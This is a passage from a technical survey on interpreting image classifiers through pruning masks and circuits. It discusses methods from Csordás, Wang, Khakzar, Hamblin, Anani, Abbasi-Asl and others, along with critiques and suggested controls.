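$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \log\left(\log U_1 / \log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right), \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly $s$ is pushed towards 0 or 1, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose $l = 2$, so that the gate should be open 88% of the time. If the two random numbers are equal, the logarithm is zero, $s$ is 0.88 and the gate opens. If they are 0.01 and 0.9, the logarithm is 3.78, $s$ is 0.14 and the gate closes.

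The probability comes out exactly right. Rearranging the formula shows that the gate opens whenever $U_1$ is greater than $U_2^{e^l}$. For a given $U_2$ this has probability $1 - U_2^{e^l}$, and averaging over $U_2$ gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{e^l + 1} = \sigma(l)$$

The network then runs with $b$, so every weight is fully present or fully absent. The *straight-through estimator* computes the gradient as if the gate's value had been $s$, which changes smoothly with $l$. In the second draw above, the gate is closed but $s$ has a slope of $0.14 \times 0.86 = 0.12$, so $l$ still receives a correction. The gradient is approximate, but the errors do not build up from layer to layer, because each gate acts directly on a weight and any path back to it passes through the estimator only once. Csordás and colleagues also draw several masks for each batch of images to reduce the noise. After training, they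 keep the weights whose gates are open with probability above one half.

If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the behaviour doesn't need, and if it is too strong, the mask removes some that the behaviour does need. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty's strength on the full task, where the right answer is known. They raise it until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it until the masked network keeps about 95% of its original performance.

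Fitting a mask is a kind of training, as Koster and colleagues showed by getting a random network to read digits after masking and flipping its weights. Csordás and colleagues checked that their own masks had not created new abilities this way by applying each mask to only the early or only the late layers. If masking had changed what one half of the network computed, that half should no longer have worked with the untouched one. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network without convolutions, which they suspect had several parallel ways of doing its task.

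### Weights that only one task needs

A fitted mask shows that the weights it keeps are sufficient for a task. To test whether they are also necessary, Csordás and colleagues *invert* the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the ones it removed.

They tried this first on arithmetic. A network received four two-digit numbers and had to give the last two digits of the sum of each pair. They fitted a mask to the first sum, then inverted it to remove the weights it had selected. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, then got 2% of the first sums right and 100% of the second. A network without recurrence got 20% and 94%. So the two sums relied on largely separate weights, although the operation was the same. The method worked less well when the two tasks were addition and multiplication with shared inputs and outputs, because an inverted mask also removes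 every weight that both tasks use.

In another version of the addition test, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers complete. The network got about 90% of both sums right, so the hidden layers must have contained other subnetworks that could do the first sum without any of the hidden weights in the mask. The mask contained one of several sufficient sets of weights, as in Mozer and Smolensky's pruning with the toy trains.

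The classes of an image classifier share many weights, so inverting a mask would harm performance on all the classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues therefore fitted one mask to all ten classes and ten more masks to nine classes each, leaving out a different class from each. A weight used only to recognise aeroplanes should be missing from the mask fitted without them. They did not let these masks change the output layer, since a mask could then have excluded aeroplanes just by cutting the connections to the aeroplane output.

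In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class was 40% to 60% lower than with the mask for all ten classes, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. The losses were smaller when the small network was trained without dropout. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the loss on the missing class was close to 100%. Without the weights for the missing class, the networks mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, and confused cats and dogs with each other.

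These losses may overstate how many weights serve a single class. The network still has an output for aeroplanes while the nine-class mask is being fitted, and any score it gives to that output counts as an error. Closing a gate that raises the aeroplane score therefore lowers the training loss, beyond the saving from the general penalty on open gates. As a result, the search may remove weights that the other classes use a little.

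Csordás and colleagues fitted masks to pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, twice for each pair, in ten networks. The two masks shared 93% of the weights that at least one of them kept. Both came from the same trained network, so the comparison isn't affected by channels swapping places between networks. The overlap shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that only one subnetwork is adequate, because a search that always starts with nearly all gates open could settle on the same one of several.

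### Class masks that train along with the weights

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Carrying out CNN Channel Pruning in a White Box*, also fit masks to classes, but their aim is to compress the network, and they train its weights at the same time. Each channel gets one adjustable number per class. When a picture of a cat goes through the network in training, each channel's map is multiplied by its "cat" number. A penalty shrinks numbers of little use. Each channel's score is the sum of its numbers over all classes. They remove the channels with the lowest scores in the whole network, then fine-tune the network at length.

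For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, this removed 55.6% of the computation and raised accuracy from 93.26% to 93.54%. When each channel had a single number instead of one for each class, accuracy fell by 1.43 points at a similar level of pruning. But the ranking also sets each layer's width, so part of the gain may come from better widths rather than a better choice of channels.

Choosing the "cat" numbers requires the correct label, so the method can leak the answer to the network. If a layer turns on channel 1 for cats and channel 2 for dogs, later layers can identify the class from the active channel without using the picture. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain label, the network converged within one epoch, and the pruned version ended up 2.12 points less accurate than the original. They therefore mix in the numbers for all the other classes with random strengths, which makes the label harder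 to recover. Some of the answer may still leak through, because the correct class always enters at full strength.

Adding up a channel's class numbers to get its score also works against channels that matter mainly to one class. In a ten-class problem, a channel with 0.3 for every class scores 3.0. A channel with 1.0 for one class and 0.1 for the other nine scores 1.9 and is pruned first, though it may matter far more to that one class. The channels were changing while the class numbers were being fitted, so even before fine-tuning the numbers are weak evidence about the network that Zhang and colleagues started with.

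Other class-specific methods use no gates. In *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components* (2026), Formica, Bombarda and colleagues train decision trees to recognise a class from the activations of single neurons in VGG-19, and keep the neurons that appear in the trees' rules. This is a practical way to shrink a network for a narrower task, but a tree can pick a neuron whose activity correlates with the class even if that activity doesn't affect the network's answer.

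### A routing path for each image

A class contains many kinds of picture, and the network may handle them differently. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, fit a new set of channel gates to every single image. Their objective is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\sum_{c} p_c \log q_c(\lambda) + \gamma \sum_j \lambda_j$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the full network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c(\lambda)$ is the gated network's probability for the same class. The target is the full network's own prediction, so the method applies equally to images that the network gets wrong. All gates start at 1. Wang and colleagues run 30 steps of gradient descent and keep the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave the top class unchanged.

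They applied this to VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. On average, about 570 of the 4,224 channels (13.5%) had gates above zero. The correct class was among the gated network's top five guesses for 88.5% of the images, compared with 90.0% for the full network. Two simpler methods, which removed the smallest weights or the weakest channels until the prediction changed, had to keep about 89%.

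The comparison is biased in favor of the gates because they can take any value up to 10, rather than only 0 or 1, so a surviving channel can become stronger to make up for the missing ones. Suppose three channels add 4, 1 and 1 to the score of the winning class. With all gates at 1, the score is 6 and the gates add up to 3. A gate of 1.5 on the first channel and 0 on the others gives the same score with half the penalty. The path then contains one channel, although the other two provided a third of the original score. At its normal strength, the first channel would give only 4, which might not be enough to win. The 13.5% is therefore the share of channels that are enough once their strengths have changed.

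Wang and colleagues also tested whether the channels on a path are necessary. In the full network, they switched off the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, about five or six channels per image. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.8 percentage points. When they switched off every channel on the path, accuracy was close to zero.

The second result is no surprise, because Ghorbani and Zou broke Inception-v3 by removing about a tenth of its filters at random. The first is more impressive, but Wang and colleagues compared it only with removing the path channels in the opposite order, not with removing the same number of random channels from the same layers.

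The gates contain information about the picture. In late layers, images of the same class have similar gates. Within the class of tench, a freshwater fish, the gates separated side views of the fish from pictures of anglers holding it up. In 52% of cases, human judges found groupings based on the gates more consistent than groupings based on ordinary activations from a late layer. They found the activation groupings more consistent in 22%.

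Wang and colleagues also looked at *adversarial* images, which carry tiny changes designed to fool the network. The gates for such an image resembled those of the original picture in early layers and those of the false class in late layers. Given one altered image and one real one, a classifier trained on the gates would score the altered image as more suspicious about 90% of the time. The gates are therefore a useful summary of how the network responds to an image. This doesn't establish that the channels with open gates produced the response, since a summary of the activations can be informative for the same reason.

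### Waking neurons that were silent

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021). Removing one part of a network can switch on another part that was inactive for the image. For example, a neuron that receives 1 from one input and −1.5 from another outputs $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1.5) = 0$. If the second input is removed, the output becomes $\text{ReLU}(1) = 1$.

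A neuron that wakes up in this way can take over the work of one that the mask has removed. Let the two inputs have activities $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, and let the next layer contain two neurons:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.5)$$

The output is $u + v$. In the full network $u$ is silent and $v$ supplies the whole output.

| Parts kept | $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
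| All | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ and $v$ | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $u$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two masks are equally small and reproduce the output equally well, so they score the same on the objective. Only the mask with $b$ and $v$ describes how the full network got its answer. The other mask includes $u$, which is sufficient to produce the output even though the full network didn't use it, like the backup components in Mueller's examples.

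To see how far this could go in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately perverse pruning method. At each step, it ranks neurons by activation times gradient and removes the lowest-ranked active neuron. Silent neurons score exactly zero and would normally be removed first, but this method keeps them. As the active neurons are removed, some of the silent ones become active and preserve the output.

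They ran this on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When 90% of the neurons were removed, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the full network. With the method of Wang and colleagues, the figure was about 8%. This lower figure depends on starting all the gates at 1, which preserves the original pattern of activity at the beginning of the search. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the paths departed much further from that pattern.

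The 69% figure shows what the objective permits, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary method goes wrong. Hu and colleagues' counts of zeros also showed that silent neurons are common in VGG-16, so even a random mask would include a large share of them. By comparison, 8% is quite low, and Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is why the original routing paths looked meaningful. But Wang and colleagues did not present the starting value as a safeguard, and changing it would produce a path that still preserves the prediction but describes the network much less well.

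### Selecting by contribution

The alternative that Khakzar and colleagues propose is to measure every neuron's contribution while the network is still whole, then keep the largest contributors. One of their two scores is the absolute value of activation times gradient, as in the pruning score of Molchanov and colleagues, but for a single image and a single output. The other, based on *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient while the activations rise from zero to their actual values:

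$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\Phi$ is the output as a function of the activations $a$ in one layer. Averaging the gradient matters when an activation's effect levels off. Suppose the output equals $a$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and the activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the first score is zero, although removing the neuron would lower the output by 1. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the integrated score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

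Both scores include the neuron's activation as a factor, so an inactive neuron always scores zero and cannot enter the path. This baseline treats zero activation as the absence of a signal. Khakzar and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that active neurons detect features and inactive ones mark features as missing. But a missing feature can also be evidence. An inactive bed channel, for example, can help rule out a bedroom, yet it still scores zero.

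One of several checks on the selected paths was to generate an artificial picture that maximised the output for "fig" with only 2% of the neurons available. The picture showed recognisable figs for paths chosen by contribution, but looked like noise for most paths chosen by pruning. The routing method with gates started at 1 was again an exception.

They also used the paths to rate the pixels of each image, removed the highest-rated pixels from the whole dataset and retrained the classifier. If the ratings are good, accuracy should fall quickly. They measured the fall by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10 the area was 0.574 for integrated gradients applied to neurons and 0.741 for the same method applied directly to pixels.

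That test supports the pixel ratings more directly than it supports the paths. To compute the ratings, Khakzar and colleagues held all the neurons outside the path at their original values. This leaves the output for that image unchanged whichever neurons are on the path, so the procedure does not require the path to work alone. Ranking contributions identifies channels the network used but doesn't show that they suffice, whereas fitting gates finds channels that suffice but doesn't show that the network used them. Contribution scores can also miss backups, for the same reasons that single removals can. It would make sense to combine the two approaches by choosing neurons by contribution, switching off all the others, and counting how many of the remaining neurons were inactive before.

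### The kernels behind one feature

A mask can also target one channel's feature map instead of the classifier's answer. Hamblin and colleagues choose a channel anywhere in the network and look for the few kernels that are enough to produce its feature map. Such a set is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the rest is switched off. Instead of training gates, they score every kernel once on the full network and keep the highest scorers, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

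If $a_p$ is the entry at position $p$ of the grid that one kernel produces, $M$ is the number of positions and $f$ is the target channel's activation, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{p=1}^{M} \left| a_p \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_p} \right|$$

This score resembles that of Molchanov and colleagues, except that it uses $f$ instead of the loss and takes the absolute value before averaging. If a kernel raises the target in one corner of the picture and lowers it in another, both effects therefore add to its score. When the target is a whole feature map, Hamblin and colleagues use the sum of the absolute values of its activations. They sum the scores over 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class.

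To test a circuit, they run the same images through the full network and the circuit, then correlate the target channel's activations in the two. They did this for 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet and ResNet18. This gradient-based score and two others did about equally well, and all three did better than the size of the kernel's weights. This is expected, because a kernel can have large weights and be important to the classifier without affecting the target channel.

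Channels differed widely in how many kernels they needed. Hamblin and colleagues trained one AlexNet with an extra penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. In its last three convolutional layers, every channel kept a correlation above 0.99 when half the kernels had been pruned. With further pruning, some channels deteriorated quickly, while others survived the loss of 99.9% of their kernels.

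One channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels before it, and keeping just 13 of them was enough to produce activations highly correlated with the channel's original ones. A circuit this small can be drawn in a single diagram, from the pixels to the channel. The diagram suggests that the channel mostly responds to a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although an artificial image that strongly activates the channel in the full network looks complicated.

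However, correlation is a lenient test. If the channel's activations on four images are 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the circuit gives 5, 6, 7 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1. Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that turned every high activation into a low one could also pass. They point out that the original values are easy to recover from the circuit's values. A researcher can do this by fitting a line, but the next layer cannot, and it would receive 5 where it used to receive 0. The 13 kernels account for the pattern of the channel's responses, but the classifier might not work if they replaced the full computation. A circuit for a channel also does not show whether the classifier relies on that channel.

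### Separate circuits for separate responses

Some channels respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. A channel in the last convolutional layer of the penalised AlexNet responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two kinds of picture may share a pattern that people overlook, or the channel may combine two separate computations. Feature maps alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the channel would be active for both kinds of picture either way.

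Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels separately on terriers and on cylinders, and pruned the network once for each. They measured how far the activations moved from their original values, which is a stricter test than correlation. The terrier circuit kept its response to terriers after it had lost much of its response to cylinders, and the cylinder circuit did the opposite. The two circuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer and fewer in later layers. This supports the idea that two computations feed into one channel.

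The circuits differed because of what was in the pictures, not simply because each was fitted to a different set. Hamblin and colleagues tested this by mixing the pictures of terriers and cylinders, dividing the mixture at random and fitting a circuit to each half. These two circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other's pictures.

They also studied a channel that responds to circles. They drew quarter-circles of many sizes and angles and fitted a circuit to one of them. The circuit still responded to arcs of all sizes at that angle but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for a second angle shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. The full channel therefore seems to respond to circles by combining separate detectors for arcs at different angles. It also responds negatively to right-angled corners, which depends on other kernels and may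 keep it from responding to squares.

### Masks that survive a change of images

All these masks depend on the images used to fit them. A terrier circuit should be fitted to images of terriers, but swapping one terrier photograph for another should not change it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that such small changes to the images will not alter the circuit. The guarantee works with any method of finding circuits.

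In their main tests on images, the underlying method takes 50 photographs of one ImageNet class. It scores the 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks in a ResNet-101 and keeps a fixed share of each block. The certified version repeats this many times:

1. Delete each photograph with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Find the circuit for the remaining photographs and record which channels it contains.
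3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Keep a channel if the results show, with high confidence, that it would appear in more than 95% of such circuits. Reject it if it would be absent from more than 95%, and otherwise abstain.

Channels in the abstain group stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. With a probability of 0.6 a random sample omits that photograph, and the replacement then makes no difference. So the replacement can change the result in at most 40% of samples, and a channel with over 95% of the votes keeps over 55%, which is still a majority. With $r$ replacements, a sample omits all of them with a probability of $0.6^r$. In general, if $p$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the voting threshold, the majority is safe as long as

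$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$ the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. Covering changes to five would require deleting 90% of the photographs each time, leaving about five. The guarantee is also only that the majority stays the same, not that it still reaches the 95% threshold. After the replacement, a channel might have only 56% of the votes, and a new run of the whole procedure would then abstain on it.

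In practice the circuits were more stable than the guarantee requires. When Anani and colleagues searched again with images from other collections, certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did. They were also smaller and apparently far more accurate:

| Images | Full network | Best ordinary circuit | Best certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83%, with 70% of channels | 95%, with 34% of channels |
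| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73%, with 40% | 93%, with 27% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60%, with 40% | 94%, with 34% |

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so these accuracies need careful interpretation. An "African crocodile" circuit would score 100% even if it gave that label to every picture. Removing the channels that support other classes makes a circuit more prone to this error. The ImageNet accuracies also come from the photographs used to find the circuits.

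The full network gets about 7% on ImageNet-A, so a circuit that gets 94% does not reproduce it faithfully. Anani and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that certification removes misleading cues and isolates the concept. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those in the abstain group responded to hands and wrists. But the network may well use wrists to recognise watches, much as one of Ghorbani and Zou's important filters for "dumbbell" responded to people with visible arms. In that case, leaving out the wrist channels gives a cleaner representation of a watch but makes the circuit less faithful to the network. One could test how much of the watch circuit's accuracy comes from recognising watches by running it on photographs of other objects and counting how often it still predicts "digital watch".

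## Looking at the feature maps of kept and removed channels

Anani and colleagues judged their watch circuit partly by eye, and many interpretations of pruning masks also rely partly on visual inspection. A researcher looks at the kept and removed channels, describes what each responds to, and concludes that the network relies more on one kind of pattern than another. Whether this conclusion holds depends on how the channels were viewed and what a random mask would have looked like.

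### Ways to view a channel

The simplest way to look at a channel is to draw its feature map as a picture that is bright where the activation is high. This shows where in the input image the channel responded, but not what it responded to. A bright spot on a dog's ear could be a response to the ear, to brown fur or to the edge between fur and sky. In the first layer, a viewer can also look at the filter itself, which forms a small coloured patch because its three kernels act on the input image's red, green and blue values.

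Another way is to collect the image patches that activate a channel most strongly. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) fed a million patches to AlexNet and displayed the top nine for each filter. If all nine contain a diagonal line, "diagonal" is a reasonable label, but the filter may respond almost as strongly to quite different things among the other 999,991 patches.

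Researchers can also synthesise an image that excites the channel. They start with random noise $x$ and repeatedly change every pixel in the direction that raises the channel's activation $a_j$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a_j(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows the result for the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but people can't recognise anything in it. Practical methods therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, so the picture depends on both the constraints and the channel.

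Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a calculation. They combined several image collections with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels. The method has three steps:

1. Find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
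2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the region above that threshold.
3. Compare the marked region $M_j$ with the region $L_c$ labelled for each concept.

The score is the ratio used in the Jaccard distance, shared area divided by total area covered, with both areas added up over the images:

$$\text{IoU}_{j,c} = \frac{\sum |M_j \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_j \cup L_c|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

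The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 5,000 and they share 300, the score is 300/5,700, or 0.053. The channel gets the label even though 70% of what it marks lies outside the concept. But each channel marks only 0.5% of positions, so the threshold can be too high for common concepts. Every pixel has one of 11 colour labels, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A channel that marked only pixels of such a colour would score at most about 0.055, and if the colour covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, the channel could not reach 0.04.

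Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels fitted the patches that most excited each channel. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first and 56% in the second. They accepted more of the descriptions written by people, with 91% in the fifth layer, 82% in the first and 76% in the second. The automatic labels are least reliable in early layers, partly because the concept list had few suitable words for their patterns. A person's description of a channel could also differ from its automatic label, for example "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk".

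### Kept and removed filters in AlexNet

The best-known attempt to interpret a pruning mask by viewing filters is the AlexNet study by Abbasi-Asl and Yu. They score filter $i$ in layer $L$ by its *classification accuracy reduction*, or CAR, which is the accuracy lost when the filter is removed:

$$\text{CAR}(i, L) = \text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}_{-i,L})$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the current network and $\mathcal{N}_{-i,L}$ is the same network without the filter. The method removes the filter with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores, and repeats. Recomputing matters because a filter can become important once another filter that does the same job is removed, but it is slow. *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2021), a later version of the work, reports that pruning the 96 filters of the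 first layer took 72 hours.

They pruned the second layer until accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57% to 54%, which removed 102 of its 256 filters. They then sorted all 256 by hand into 30 groups with similar top patches and found that the algorithm tended to keep at least one filter from each group. They concluded that the removed filters were redundant.

The mask also seemed to preserve shape more than colour. Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded mainly to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu took this as a sign that shape often matters most for recognising objects.

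Some of the 102 removals appear to have depended on retraining. A companion paper, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017), lists 154 remaining filters at 54% accuracy with retraining, which matches 102 removals. Without retraining, 189 filters had to stay, so only 67 could be removed. In the 2021 version, retraining adjusted the other layers but kept the filters in the pruned layer fixed. This changes the network less than retraining every layer, but about a third of the removed filters could be removed only because the rest of the network adapted.

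Abbasi-Asl and Yu also measure how much accuracy each class loses when a filter is removed, and label the filter with the classes that lose the most. Their examples are three of the most important filters in the fifth layer. One mattered most for classes such as "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", and its top patches contained smooth curves. Another mattered for insects and birds, and its top patches showed their heads. The third mattered for oboes, banjos and other long objects.

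These labels have an advantage over top patches because they reflect what the network loses without the filter, not just what activates it. But with 1,000 classes, some of the worst losses will be due to chance, as in the similar measurements by Zhou and colleagues. People can also easily find a common theme when they see the patches and class names side by side. In a stricter test, people would match the class lists to the patches for all 256 filters in the layer.

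### Are colour filters dispensable?

Finding 17 colour filters among 20 is more surprising if the layer has few colour filters overall. If half of the 96 filters in the first layer respond to colour, a random choice of 20 would include 17 or more only about 4 times in 10,000. If half of the 256 in the second layer do, a random choice of 20 would include 14 or more about 5% of the time. The first-layer result would then be strong evidence and the second-layer result much weaker. Both would be weaker if most filters responded to colour.

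Colour may be essential to some classes even if the algorithm does favour shape. In the companion paper, Abbasi-Asl and Yu found that most of the classes that did worse after pruning were colour-specific, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster. Such losses are hidden in overall accuracy, as with the bed channel. The early removal of colour filters is therefore evidence that few classes depend on them, not that they are useless to the network.

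An experiment that alters pictures instead of filters supports the ranking of shape above colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from photographs and tested several classifiers on the altered versions. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 92% of its original accuracy on greyscale pictures and 80% on pictures with the texture smoothed away. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

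The test used 16 broad categories, such as aeroplane and knife, so it would not detect a network that could no longer tell a lorikeet from another bird. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may cause some of the drop in accuracy. With those reservations, the result agrees with the pruning study for everyday photographs, but it does not hold for every kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy in most of the collections.

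### Would a random mask also keep every group?

Sorting 256 filters into 30 groups gives an average of about 8.5 filters per group. Suppose a mask removes 40% of the filters at random. It empties a group of eight only if it happens to remove all eight, which has a probability of about

$$0.4^8 \approx 0.0007$$

or 7 in 10,000. If all 30 groups were about this size, a random mask would leave at least one filter in every group about 98% of the time. The survival of the groups is then no evidence that the algorithm recognises redundancy.

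Small groups would make a better test:

| Filters in the group | Chance that removing 40% at random empties it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 0.07% |

If ten of the groups were pairs, for instance, a random mask would keep at least one channel from every pair only about 17% of the time. The sizes of the groups therefore matter more than their number.

The number of filters kept also fits poorly with the idea that filters in a group are interchangeable. If one filter could replace its whole group, the algorithm could have kept only 30 of the 256, one per group. It kept 154, about five per group, and accuracy still fell by 3 points.

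The 2021 version gives more detail and slightly different counts. It reports 103 removed filters instead of 102, 20 groups instead of 30, and 15 colour filters instead of 17 among the first 20 removed from the first layer. At least some of the difference must come from how the filters were sorted, since a layer of 256 filters doesn't divide into a fixed number of visual groups. With 20 groups, the average size is nearly 13, which makes survival even less informative.

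The algorithm kept nearly all the filters in some groups. It removed none of the eight filters for diagonal patterns, none of the six for the opposite diagonal, and one of the nine for curves. A random mask would remove at most one of these 23 filters only about once in 8,000 tries. This is better evidence that the mask is selective, though these three groups were singled out after the pruning, from 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 groups. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer that diagonals and curves are important in this layer. If so, the result counts against their other claim, that filters with similar top patches are redundant, because the algorithm kept all eight filters in the first diagonal group even though they looked alike to the people who sorted them.

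In the third layer, the algorithm removed 170 of 384 filters, or 44%. It removed four of the eight filters for dog heads and four of the eight for blobs. Abbasi-Asl and Yu interpret this as redundancy in those groups, but random removal at the same rate would take 3.5 out of eight on average. The algorithm also removed two of the seven diagonal filters, and a random mask would remove two or fewer about a third of the time.

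A good, easy control would start with people who haven't seen the mask sorting the filters into groups. A computer would then draw thousands of random masks that each remove 102 filters from the layer, and count how many groups each mask empties and how unevenly its removals are spread across groups. If the real mask empties fewer groups than nearly all the random ones, the algorithm does protect variety. Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned each layer at random ten times, but they used those random masks to compare accuracy.

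This would still not show that the filters in a group can replace each other. To test that, one could keep as many filters in each group as the original mask did, but choose them at random. If the filters are interchangeable, accuracy without retraining should stay about the same.

Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used correlations instead of sorting by eye. They trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as smiling or black hair, and computed how strongly the activations of its 128 channels correlate. From each highly correlated pair, they removed the channel with the smaller L1 norm. This preserved accuracy better than removing channels at random, which supports the idea that channels with similar activity can replace one another. But part of the advantage may come from choosing the smaller norm. Comparing the results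 with those from randomly formed pairs would separate the two effects.

### Clearer maps in kept channels

Some studies look at feature maps for single pictures instead of top patches. Adamczewski and Park (2021), in *Dirichlet Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, freeze a trained network and multiply each channel in a layer by an adjustable share. The shares add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The method represents uncertainty about the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. After fitting it, Adamczewski and Park remove the channels with the lowest shares and retrain the network.

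They then compared first-layer maps. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the maps of important channels showed the object clearly, while those of less important channels could be hard to make out. For LeNet, they displayed the maps of the three most important channels and the least important one on a few pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Each of the top three had strong activations in a few distinctive places, which hardly overlapped with those of the other two. The map of the lowest-ranked channel was fainter and more scattered.

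A faint map and a low share may measure nearly the same thing. If a channel's activations are weak, it usually contributes little to the next layer, so the fitting procedure is unlikely to give it a large share. A map that looks clear to a person also need not be useful to the classifier. For example, a first-layer filter that copied the brightness of each pixel would give the clearest map without detecting any pattern.

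The comparison also covers only a few maps. Adamczewski and Park present them as illustrations and leave a more rigorous approach to future work. One such approach would be to have people rate the clarity of every channel's maps for many pictures, without telling them which channels were kept, and check whether the ratings predict the mask.

### Image-like masks in networks without convolutions

The pattern of a mask can be studied without selecting examples. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained fully connected networks, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, so the design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. They used ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and pruned the networks in rounds, as Paganini and Forde did with LeNet. Each round removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in each hidden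 layer and reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training.

With 99% of the weights gone, accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%. Both figures are low, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give only 0.1%. The first-layer units with the most surviving connections looked much like the filters of a convolutional network. Each unit's connections covered a small area of the picture and often formed horizontal or vertical lines. The weights often alternated between positive and negative across a line, as in an edge detector.

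The pictures of these masks show the most connected units, and units nearer the middle of the ranking had no such clear structure. But Pellegrini and Biroli also measured the pattern over the whole layer. For every distance and direction between two pixels, they counted how many pairs at that separation were connected to the same unit. The surviving connections tended to link nearby pixels to the same unit, while random pruning gave no such pattern. When they removed whole units from the pruned network, accuracy fell much faster if they began with the most connected ones.

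They then kept the pictures but changed the task, merging the 1,000 classes into ten either by meaning ("dog", "device" and so on) or arbitrarily, by class number. With meaningful groups, accuracy reached 36% and the local masks appeared again. With arbitrary groups, it reached 13% at best, and the mask looked like the result of random pruning. The same thing happened when they kept the original classes but used only a small fraction of the training pictures. The local pattern therefore appears when the network learns something that works on new pictures, rather than coming from the pictures alone or from the pruning method.

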